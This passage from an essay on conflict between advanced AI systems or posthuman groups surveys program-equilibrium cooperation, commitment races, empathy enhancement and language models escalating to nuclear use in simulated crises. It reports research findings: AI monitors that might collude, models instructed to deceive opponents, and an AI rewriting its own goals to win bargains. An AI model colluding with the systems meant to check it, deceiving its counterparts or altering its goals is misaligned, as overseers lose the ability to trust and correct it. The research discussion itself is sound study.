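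Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can make statements about their own proofs, such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The formula □*S* means "there is a proof of *S*", so □*S* → *S* means "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true". The theorem says that if the system can prove □*S* → *S*, it can also prove *S*. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system believes □*S* → *S* for every statement, yet the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

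With two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let *X* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *Y* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of *X*, so □*X* → *Y*. Likewise, □*Y* → *X*.
3. A proof of "*X* and *Y*" would yield a proof of each. By step 2, both would then be true, so □(*X* and *Y*) → (*X* and *Y*).
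4. Peano Arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows directly from how the programs work.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "*X* and *Y*".
6. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The result depends on FairBot defecting unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A more trusting program might cooperate unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. But the same argument, with defection in place of cooperation, shows that two of these programs would defect against each other. Rivals who designed their programs by intuition could easily choose the one that leads to mutual defection.

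FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use different systems of proof, which makes it much better than CliqueBot for rivals who have developed separately. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so passes up an easy gain, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but takes 50 points from an unconditional cooperator and leaves it with 12. A harmless group that never retaliated would therefore be safer among PrudentBots if it learned to retaliate.

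The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If it is too low, both defect. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, how high the limit must be is still an open problem, so nobody yet knows whether finding such proofs would take too much computation to be practical. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since used a computer to check the theory's main results, which removes doubts about the logic but not about the amount of computation needed.

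Simulation may be more practical than proof. A program could run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this problem with a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates how its opponent would act against it and copies that action. If the probability is 5 percent, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each one before it copies the cooperation. A program that always defects can exploit this one 5 percent of the time, which brings the defector's average to 26.25 points, still far below 48. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, stress that programs of this kind respond the same way to any two opponents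 that behave alike, however different their code.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

Language models are too complicated for anyone to prove much about what they will do. But they can write simple programs to play games for them, and they can read the programs that others write. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) began by testing how well models read such programs. Models were given the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when revealing names and comments had been removed from the code, and 84 percent of the time when every name had been replaced with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

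Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Between matches, each copy could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Deceptive players did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types did best against cooperative players, which lost only moderately to players trying to exploit them.

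Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of player would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive players were both stable. In the other game, players collected coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the opponent's colour reduced the opponent's score by 2 points. Players that simply maximised their score took over the whole population in that game.

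Transparency may not fully explain the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and later relied mainly on their opponents' past behavior, which rivals who meet repeatedly can observe without seeing any code. The models have improved a great deal since, so the reading scores probably understate what current systems can do. But even a small error rate could be serious if the program controlled weapons.

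*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, can read the recipient's strategy before deciding whether to split a sum of money equally or take it all. The recipient can do nothing about the decision. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, read each pair of strategies and decided what the dictator would do. Every strategy played both roles against every other.

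The best of the nine strategies shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always took came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Four of the nine took everything from the unconditional sharer, including one whose rule was to reward reciprocal cooperation. Glass set the payoffs so that the recipient of a share gained about five times what the giver lost, but he reports that conditional cooperation also did well over a wide range of other payoffs.

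The game is more like an encounter between a powerful group and a helpless one than the prisoner's dilemma is. But each strategy was the dictator half the time, so no player was permanently weak. A group that expected always to be stronger would have less reason to care how its strategy looked to others.

Two of the more sophisticated strategies took everything from each other. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters. The other treated each player as that player would treat someone who shared with everyone. Both rules were meant to support cooperation, and each side could read the other's rule in full, but the first rule punished players who shared with everyone, while the second protected them. Posthuman groups with different ideas of justice could come into conflict in the same way, and greater openness would make their disagreement clearer without resolving it.

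Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation and made cooperation more likely to spread. They also see a risk that AI systems people had set to check on each other could use the same transparency to collude.

### When proof comes too late or costs too much

Whether any of this helps could depend on the order in which AI systems gain their abilities. Clifton suggests that early systems may be able to start a destructive war well before they can inspect a rival's mind or design a trustworthy successor. They would then be little better than humans at resolving disputes over who is stronger and whose promises can be trusted. Even systems that could make themselves transparent might delay doing so if it took a long time and a rival was using that time to arm.

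An AI would also have to show that the code it disclosed was the code it actually ran. A state could publish a peaceful program and use a different one to control its missiles. Disclosing the code could also reveal secrets, such as how much the state is willing to lose. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, so that an AI can reveal one without the other. But today's neural networks are not neatly separated in this way, and their commitments may be spread across billions of numbers. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that different systems may use incompatible methods of commitment. Developers might have to agree on common standards in advance, and rivals are not always willing to do that.

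Some minds may be too complex for others to verify their intentions. Clifton imagines two vast AI civilisations whose willingness to fight depends on so many factors that the only way to discover it is to run computationally intensive simulations of what they would do. As AI systems become more capable, they get better at inspecting each other, but there is also more in each system to inspect.

Stronger commitment creates a different danger, because it makes threats as well as promises more credible. Suppose that A can do 40 units of damage to B while losing 10 itself, and demands 30 to refrain. B can normally ignore the demand, since A would only lose by carrying out the threat. But if A can bind itself to carry it out, and thinks there is an even chance that B will give in, A's expected gain from making the threat is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. A will therefore make the threat, and half the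 time it will have to carry it out.

If B could bind itself never to pay, and prove this to A beforehand, A would have no reason to threaten. Perfect commitment on both sides might therefore be safe, while a partial improvement in the ability to commit could make matters worse. Clifton thinks this is possible and reports that unpublished modelling by his research group supports it. Rivals would have to pass through the partial stage to reach perfect commitment.

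### Incompatible commitments

Rivals can also destroy each other with commitments that work perfectly. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both crash. A dispute over a prize worth 100 can have the same structure, with each side either standing firm on a demand for 70 or giving way. If both stand firm, they go to war. Each has an even chance of winning the prize but loses 40 in the fighting whatever the outcome, so each has an expected payoff of 10. The table lists A's payoff first.

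| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A stands firm | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

Suppose both sides must commit before they learn what the other has done. If A thinks B will give way with probability *s*, standing firm is worth 70*s* + 10(1 − *s*) to A, and giving way is worth 50*s* + 30(1 − *s*). Standing firm is better whenever *s* is above one half. The same is true for B, so if each thinks the other is more likely than not to give way, both will commit to standing firm and go to war.

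Each side's only mistake was to guess wrongly what the other would commit to, and proof of those commitments would come too late to help. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or broken a promise. Both know exactly how much damage the war will do, and both would have preferred any outcome in which at least one side gave way.

A side does very well if it commits first and can show that it has. Once B sees that A cannot back down, B's best choice is to take 30. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other, perhaps before it has thought through what the other wants. Researchers call this the commitment races problem. Faster thinking may only speed up the race. A side might also refuse to look at its rival's commitments, so that the rival gains nothing by committing early.

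Conditional commitments give some protection. Clifton suggests that each side could add a clause committing it to a second round of bargaining if their demands turn out to be incompatible, a third if that fails, and so on. But a side that expects a generous second round has more reason to be stubborn in the first. The two sides might also disagree about how the later rounds should work.

### Making a failed negotiation less destructive

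Oesterheld and Conitzer have proposed a way to limit the damage without first solving the bargaining problem. As Levine explains, they consider people who delegate a game to AI agents, and ask whether those people can change the agents' options and incentives so that none of the people does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*, where a Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

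Suppose two governments leave the dispute in the last example to their AI negotiators and agree that, if both negotiators stand firm, a simulated war will decide who gets the prize. The odds are still even, but the cost to each side is only 10, so a clash is now worth 40 to each government instead of 10. The governments also tell their negotiators to bargain as if a clash were still worth 10.

The negotiators then make the same choices as before. Any deal they would have reached stays the same, but if they would have gone to war, each government gets 40 instead of 10. The change can therefore only help, however likely war is.

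The instruction is essential because negotiators who acted on the true value of 40 would do better by standing firm whatever the other side did. They would get 70 instead of 50 if the other side gave way, and 40 instead of 30 if it stood firm. They would clash every time, and a pair that would otherwise have split the prize evenly would get 40 each instead of 50. So each government needs to be sure that the other's AI really treats the simulated war as real, and that the loser will accept the result. Clifton notes that the proposal therefore relies on strong powers of commitment and disclosure.

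Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. A designer could make an AI respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds (Clifton's example), just as it would respond to a threat against its owner's real interests. A blackmailer could then get as much by threatening to simulate clouds as by threatening to kill people, and if the negotiation failed, the blackmailer would simulate clouds. The AI would still lose whatever it gave to blackmailers, and a blackmailer who doubted that the AI cared about clouds would go back to threatening people.

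### Changing one's own goals to bargain better

An AI might go further and change its own goals to make its promises believable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that promises to reward a woman named Alice if she treats it well. The AI would gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, and Alice can foresee this, so she does not treat it well. If the AI could visibly change its goals so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would believe it, and the AI would be better off even by the standards of its old goals.

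Miller and colleagues predict that an AI will change its own goals if it expects the change to serve its existing goals, if it cares how other agents treat it, and if those agents can at least partly observe its goals. An AI with no serious rivals would have no reason to change its goals. One that faced a few powerful agents would probably make some adjustments. In fierce competition among equals, an AI might replace almost all of its original goals with ones that helped it survive.

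This challenges the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues accept that the thesis holds for an AI without rivals, but argue that competition could push intelligent systems towards similar goals. Whether that would favour peace depends on the goals. An AI could make itself more honest, but it could also give itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers, or an intense aversion to giving in to blackmail. If two rivals both had this aversion, each might see the other's demands as blackmail and refuse to give way.

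The power to change goals can also make an AI harder to trust, because a good reputation means less if the AI can become a different kind of agent overnight. Miller and colleagues introduce their argument with a story about an AI that once cared only about making paperclips and adopts friendlier goals to reassure its programmers. Later it worries that its former self may have hidden a mechanism to switch it back, and it uses a lot of computing power to search its own code. If the AI cannot be sure of its own intentions, an outsider will find it even harder to be sure of them.

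The story ends with thousands of AI systems that have nearly the same goals, because competition has eliminated those with different goals. By then they have formed coalitions and fought wars over the resources of the universe. Each system aims to survive and needs resources that the others are using.

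## Proposals to prevent conflict by increasing empathy

The AI systems at the end of Miller and colleagues' story might understand one another perfectly and still fight, because none of them cares what happens to the others. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to end suffering, believes a mind that fully understood others would also care about them. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that understanding is enough and want to find drugs or genetic changes that would make people care more.

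The word "empathy" can refer to cognitive empathy, which is an accurate understanding of what another agent thinks, wants and feels, or to empathic concern, which is caring about that agent's welfare for its own sake. Either can exist without the other. A good confidence trickster understands his victims but does not care about them, while a doting grandparent may care a great deal about a teenager and understand very little about them.

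### A mind that feels what others feel

Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, begins by conceding that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but do not care, so cleverness and kindness seem largely unrelated. He answers that IQ tests measure only a small part of intelligence. *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the longer essay from which the passage comes, lists six facets of what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence. IQ tests measure only the last, which covers mathematics, pattern-matching and following rules. The others include reading other minds and exploring unfamiliar states of consciousness.

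His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A superintelligence cannot be ignorant of a basic feature of the world.
2. Experiences are such a feature, and it is part of the nature of agony that it matters.
3. A mind that knows about someone's agony but thinks it unimportant has therefore not fully grasped it. To grasp it fully would be to feel it as one's own.
4. An agent that feels another's pain as its own cannot hurt the other wantonly.

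Pearce's model for the third step is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. He imagines a posthuman version that extends to thoughts and feelings.

Pearce is right about full-spectrum minds if fully grasping an experience includes caring by definition, but a rival could be brilliant at strategy and weapons without having such a mind. If caring is not included, a superintelligent sociopath is still possible. Pearce thinks that digital computers cannot be conscious, and that an unfeeling machine could fill the world with misery without knowing what it was doing. He bases his view of computer consciousness on a conjecture about quantum effects in the brain, which he admits is not mainstream. Even if he is right, his argument gives no reason to expect empathy from rivals that run on ordinary computers. In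 a comment on Pearce's passage, Gordon Worley adds that humans model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves. An AI might model others differently, and then it would have no reason to share their pain.

The word "wantonly" also leaves war possible. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce lists modern farming, the slave trade and Auschwitz as horrors that come from evolved bias. A posthuman society that felt the pain of farm animals as its own might think it had a duty to stop a meat-eating neighbour by force.

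People might need kinder feelings before they could safely share them, so partial progress toward empathy could be worse than none. Pearce expects that brain scanning could soon let people read each other's minds. He thinks most relationships would then collapse in acrimony because so many private thoughts are unkind, though he sees why mind-reading might seem to prevent wars caused by misunderstanding.

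### The case for moral enhancement

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, when nobody could do much damage at a distance. A few states can now destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and perhaps millions of people will acquire comparable power this century through biological weapons and other technologies.

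Persson and Savulescu also argue that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, while someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could start a global epidemic much faster. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes almost any card.

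Cognitive enhancement could increase the danger by speeding up weapons research. Persson and Savulescu do not want to halt it, partly because the same research may be needed to find means of moral enhancement. They want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice through biological means as well as education. In their account, altruism combines empathy, which they define as the ability to imagine vividly what it is like to be someone else, with a concern that people should feel good rather than suffer. Their proposal therefore requires concern in addition to empathy, whereas Pearce hopes that understanding others will produce concern for them.

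The philosopher John Harris replied that better thinking would be enough, citing the decline of racism as an example. Persson and Savulescu accept that knowledge helps, but point out that people often know what is right but fail to do it. Someone can learn that racist beliefs are false and still react to strangers with hostility. Harris also objected that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that people who are already good also find some acts unthinkable, and that an enhanced person would be no less free than they are.

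*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) defends an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks those that would lead to atrocities. This would not require increasing empathy, since the machine would work just as well on people who had none.

The practical obstacles are severe. Persson and Savulescu worry that even a tiny malicious minority could cause a catastrophe, so a treatment that missed that minority would achieve little. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), adds that a worldwide institution would have to run the programme. Rules written by unenhanced people would reflect their moral defects, but enhancing people before there were any rules would be reckless. Persson and Savulescu admit that the techniques are not imminent and may well arrive too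 late.

### How concern changes the bargaining range

The bargaining example can show how much it would help if someone found a way to make rivals care about each other. When neither side cares about the other, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer a split of the 100 to war if it gives A between 50 and 70.

Now suppose that each side counts the other's outcome at a weight *a*, where its own outcome has a weight of 1. If A gets a share *x*, peace is worth *x* + *a*(100 − *x*) to A, and war is worth 50 + 30*a*. As long as *a* is less than 1, A will accept any share of at least

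(50 − 70*a*)/(1 − *a*).

The same calculation for B gives the largest share that B will let A have:

(70 − 50*a*)/(1 − *a*).

A negative weight represents spite, a willingness to pay a cost in order to make the other side worse off.

| A's weight on B's outcome | B's weight on A's outcome | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 to 90 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | About 57 to 63 |
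| −1 | −1 | None (at 60, both are indifferent) |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 to 70 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 30 to about 63 |

If each side values its rival's gains and losses half as much as its own, the range of settlements that both prefer to war is three times as wide as it would be if they were indifferent to each other. Spite of the same strength cuts the range to a third, because each side counts half of its rival's losses as its own gain. At a weight of −1, each side cares only about the gap between them, so war destroys nothing that either values, since it harms both equally.

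Developers could create an agent like that by accident. Clifton points out that if training selects the agents that do best relative to their opponents, it rewards those that give up some of their own score to lower a rival's. An agent that learned to care only about its margin of victory would put a weight of exactly −1 on its rival's score. He also suggests that an AI trained on human behaviour might copy the biases that make people more quarrelsome than they want to be.

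Concern for the other side is especially useful against commitment problems. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, no division of the prize could deter both sides. If each side gives the other's outcome a weight of 0.5, neither will attack as long as A gets between 45 and 75. With any weight above 0.2, some divisions produce a stable peace, because the attacker counts part of its victim's losses as its own.

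Private information is harder to overcome with good will. In the earlier example, A did not know whether B was weak or strong, and accepted a 30 percent chance of war to avoid offering too much. Suppose each side now gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.5. A weak B would accept an offer of zero, and a strong B would accept 30. Offering zero is worth 100 to A if B is weak and 55 if B is strong and fights, or 86.5 on average. Offering 30 is worth 85 for certain. Offering zero is slightly better, so A still risks war, partly because B's good will has made the low offer more attractive.

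Cognitive empathy could prevent that war. If A could tell which kind of B it faced, it could offer just enough to keep the peace. A weak B might not find this kind, since it would get only the least it could be persuaded to accept.

### Whether the ruthless would gain an advantage

In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (2010), the political scientist Daniel McIntosh doubts that rivals would agree to make their members more empathetic or less aggressive. He grants that each group might see some value in doing so, but argues that unless everyone can be trusted to do the same, those who refuse will have a competitive advantage.

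The bargaining example partly supports him. If only A acquires concern, the range becomes 30 to 70. If B bargains hard, it can then press A down to 30, 20 less than A would have expected from war. If they settle in the middle of the range, A's share falls from 60 to 50. A spiteful B does better still, because it refuses to let A have more than about 63.

War is nevertheless less likely than before. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is twice as wide when only A cares about its rival as when neither does, and it is still wider than with two indifferent rivals if B is spiteful. A will also still fight rather than accept less than 30. But A becomes easier to exploit as its concern for B grows, and once its weight on B's outcome passes about 0.71, it would rather surrender the whole prize than fight.

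The wolf's advantage could also grow over time. If B spends its larger share on weapons, A's chance of winning falls and B can demand more in the next dispute. A's empathy also weakens deterrence. If A gives B's welfare a weight of 0.5, a reprisal that does 20 points of damage to B counts as a loss of 10 for A, in addition to any losses A takes in carrying it out, so B has good reason to doubt that A would retaliate.

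A group might avoid this by making its concern conditional, as the successful players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did by cooperating only with those who cooperated in return. Persson and Savulescu's second disposition, the sense of justice, could help with this. They do not want to remove anger altogether, because anger in proportion to an offence can make offenders change their ways. An altruist with a sense of justice might refuse a share of 30 that a pure altruist would accept.

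But *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* points out that people disagree widely about what justice is. It takes enhancing the sense of justice to mean strengthening people's desire to do whatever they think is just. Suppose A believes its better odds of winning a war entitle it to at least 60 percent of what is in dispute, and B believes neither side deserves more than half. If both would rather fight than accept an injustice, they lose the peaceful settlement that was available when they cared only about themselves.

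### Thinking like an opponent or feeling for one

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) compared the two kinds of empathy in negotiations between business students. The researchers called considering another person's viewpoint "perspective-taking" and connecting emotionally "empathy".

In their first two experiments, pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller was planning a sailing trip and would need work afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could agree on a lower price plus a job if they discovered this option in time.

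In the first experiment, 24 of 35 pairs found such a deal. Pairs who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire were more likely to succeed, while empathy scores made no significant difference. In the second, with 76 pairs, the researchers told some buyers to imagine what the seller was thinking, others to imagine what the seller was feeling, and the rest to concentrate on their own role. Deals were reached by 76 percent of pairs in the thinking group, 54 percent in the feeling group and 39 percent in the control group. Only the thinking group clearly did better than the control group, and the gap between the thinking and feeling groups could have been due to chance. Sellers rated their treatment highest when buyers had imagined their feelings, at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in the thinking group and 5.0 in the control group.

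The third experiment distinguished the total gains from how they were divided. A recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues, some of which mattered more to one than to the other. Together they could earn up to 13,200 points by conceding on the issues they cared about less. The researchers gave the special instructions only to the recruiters.

| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total |
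|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| Imagine the candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Empathetic recruiters raised the combined total by 750 points, but they lost 423 points while their opponents gained 1,173. This resembles the case where only A cares, although the recruiters' loss was not statistically significant. Perspective-takers made both sides better off. A society worried about McIntosh's wolves would therefore have less to fear from improving its cognitive empathy than from increasing its concern for others.

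None of these students could attack an opponent who refused a deal, and those told to empathize were also told to take the other side's perspective. Later research led by Debra Gilin, one of Galinsky's co-authors, modeled war more closely. Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder* describes a game in which players decided each round whether to disarm or attack. Perspective-takers did better, while empathy gave no such advantage. Empathy was more useful in another game, where players formed coalitions and success depended on judging who was close to whom. Rivals in a world of several powers would have to form coalitions while also deciding whether to disarm or attack.

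Galinsky and colleagues illustrate the value of understanding an opponent with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Tommy Thompson, an adviser to President Kennedy who had lived with the Soviet leader Khrushchev, suggested pledging not to invade Cuba so that Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles and claim to have saved the island. Thompson did not have to feel sorry for Khrushchev to see that he needed a way to save face.

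### Empathy for one's own side

A treatment that made people more caring might increase their concern only for their own group. Experiments with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, suggest how this could happen. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (Triki, Daughters and De Dreu, 2022) reviews the evidence in humans and other animals. It describes concern for insiders and outsiders with separate weights between −1 and 1, much like those in the bargaining example.

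In one set of experiments, people in two groups of three could give money to either of two funds. Both funds benefited the giver's own group equally, but one also harmed the other group. People who had inhaled oxytocin gave more to the harmless fund than those who had inhaled a placebo, and no more or less to the harmful one. In another study, oxytocin made Dutch participants like other Dutch people more, without changing how much they liked outsiders such as Germans. Some later experiments have found that oxytocin also increased concern for outsiders, but rarely as much as for insiders.

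This kind of loyalty can still contribute to war. According to Triki and colleagues, oxytocin makes people compete harder against another group when that group threatens them or their companions. The security dilemma makes such threats common. A government whose citizens had taken the treatment would face the same bargaining range as before, but might find it easier to recruit people to fight.

These results warrant caution because later studies have failed to confirm much oxytocin research. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that six studies had failed to repeat a famous finding that the hormone increases trust. One of the original researchers then helped run a large study with a plan registered in advance, and in 2020 the team concluded that the general claim "can no longer be endorsed". The evidence that oxytocin improves cognitive empathy is also weak. In a well-known experiment, 30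 people tried to identify emotions from photographs of eyes and scored about 27 out of 36 with the hormone and 26 without it.

Results from the separate group experiments also vary with circumstances. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* cites studies in which oxytocin increased hostility to outsiders when nothing in the set-up encouraged generosity. *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) reports that oxytocin's effect depends on testosterone. A nasal spray whose effects vary from person to person would be an unreliable way to keep peace between nations.

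People also favour their own group without drugs. In 2017 Bruneau and colleagues studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. Empathy for the other group went with more willingness to help it, while empathy for one's own group went with less. This pattern may be very old. Persson and Savulescu quote the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thinks that hostility to outsiders strengthened solidarity within groups until morality emerged from it. In Choi and Bowles's 2007 formal model of this idea, altruism towards insiders and hostility to outsiders evolve together through war, because groups whose members take risks for each other have an advantage in battle.

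This favouritism is central to the psychologist Paul Bloom's case against empathy. He argues that feeling what others feel draws attention to people who are close or similar, and he recommends a more detached compassion guided by reasoning. Persson and Savulescu can accept much of this, since they want to strengthen concern and justice and expect this to weaken favouritism towards relatives. Pearce would reply that the fault lies in the limits of human empathy, since a mind that felt everyone's pain equally would have no favourites. He calls bias towards one's own ethnic group an inherited deficit that biology could repair.

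Some evidence suggests that people's bias towards their own group can change. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* reports that this bias disappeared when people took another's perspective and their own bodies released oxytocin. But any group that wanted a loyal army would have a motive to choose enhancements that increase empathy only towards its own members.

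### Minds too different to imagine

Each of these experiments involved people with the same kind of brain. Pearce's own examples show how much harder it might be for posthumans on different enhancement paths to understand one another. *The Biointelligence Explosion* describes a civilisation of intelligent bats that perceive the world by echolocation. Humans could build a device to turn the echoes into pictures or sounds, but they would still experience only pictures and sounds. Pearce argues that humans would need nerve cells like those of bats to know what the bats experience.

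Pearce also imagines a tribe of people blind from birth, one of whom takes a drug that produces visual experiences. Sighted people would know the experience is important, but he cannot explain it to the tribe and sounds insane. Better reasoning would not help the others understand, because they have never had the experience he is describing. Two groups that had redesigned their senses and emotions might be equally unable to understand each other, and Pearce thinks there could be millions of such states of consciousness. He expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to understand them all, but groups could diverge and acquire weapons long before anyone built such a superintelligence.

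Caring about others may be easier than understanding them. People protect whales without knowing what it is like to be one, and the weight *a* in the bargaining example requires only some idea of what makes the other side better or worse off. But if that idea is badly wrong, concern can lead to conflict. Pearce suggests that a benevolent superintelligence might rebuild a human being's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". He does not regard this as harm, but a neighbour who wanted to stay human would probably resist it by any means available.

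## Language models in simulated nuclear crises and a false intelligence report

Understanding the other side helped Galinsky's business students because there was a deal to find. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated a situation closer to war. Language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers and forecast each other's moves. The models often forecast well, but they mostly used their forecasts to win.

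No government has proposed letting a language model decide when to use nuclear weapons, so the study is more relevant to AI-augmented states, whose officials might ask a model for advice or rely on it for information. According to CNN, such reliance had already brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship by the spring of 2026, because a chatbot made a mistake.

### How the simulation worked

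The players were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two imaginary states had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (what it told the opponent it would do) and an action (what it did). The two could differ, so Payne could measure how often each model bluffed. Both sides moved at the same time.

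The actions came from an escalation ladder, an idea Payne took from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each of the 30 options a number but showed the models only descriptions in words.

| Value | Number of options | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender |
| 0 | 1 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
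| 3 to 100 | 11 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450, 575 and 725 | 3 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy the opponent's cities |
| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats to cities counted in full only if someone had already used a nuclear weapon.

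Each model could see what its opponent had signalled and done over the last five turns. If the opponent had made a nuclear move far beyond its signal, the record of that betrayal lasted longer, fading by about 15 percent a turn. Any action valued at 125 or more also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs, and only the side that chose it knew the escalation was unintended.

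### Whether 95 percent means threats or use

The study's best-known figure is 95 percent, but accounts differ on what it measures. In King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the figure refers to threats in the headline but to the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in a quotation from Payne.

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and that at least one side chose an action valued at 450 or more in 20 games. He counts these actions as tactical nuclear use, but that category is too broad because it includes two actions that only threaten to destroy cities. Payne also reports that models made such threats only three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, at most three of the 20 games involved threats alone, so models used nuclear weapons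 in at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent. In the one game that never reached 450, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and never went above the lowest nuclear warning.

Individual models have lower rates because a game counts toward the 95 percent even if only one side took the action. Payne counts 14 appearances for each model, including two from its game against itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
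|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to cities or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Attack on cities (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose one of the three attacks on cities. The other two were accidents in which the simulation raised GPT-5.2's choices, 950 and 725, to 1000.

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely". They crossed it in almost every game, but most turns involved warnings or conventional fighting. In one of the paper's tables, 28 actions at 450 or above were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also ended every game at that level, the total would be at most 70 of about 650 choices, or 11 percent.

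### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only one of its six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but only two of six with a deadline.

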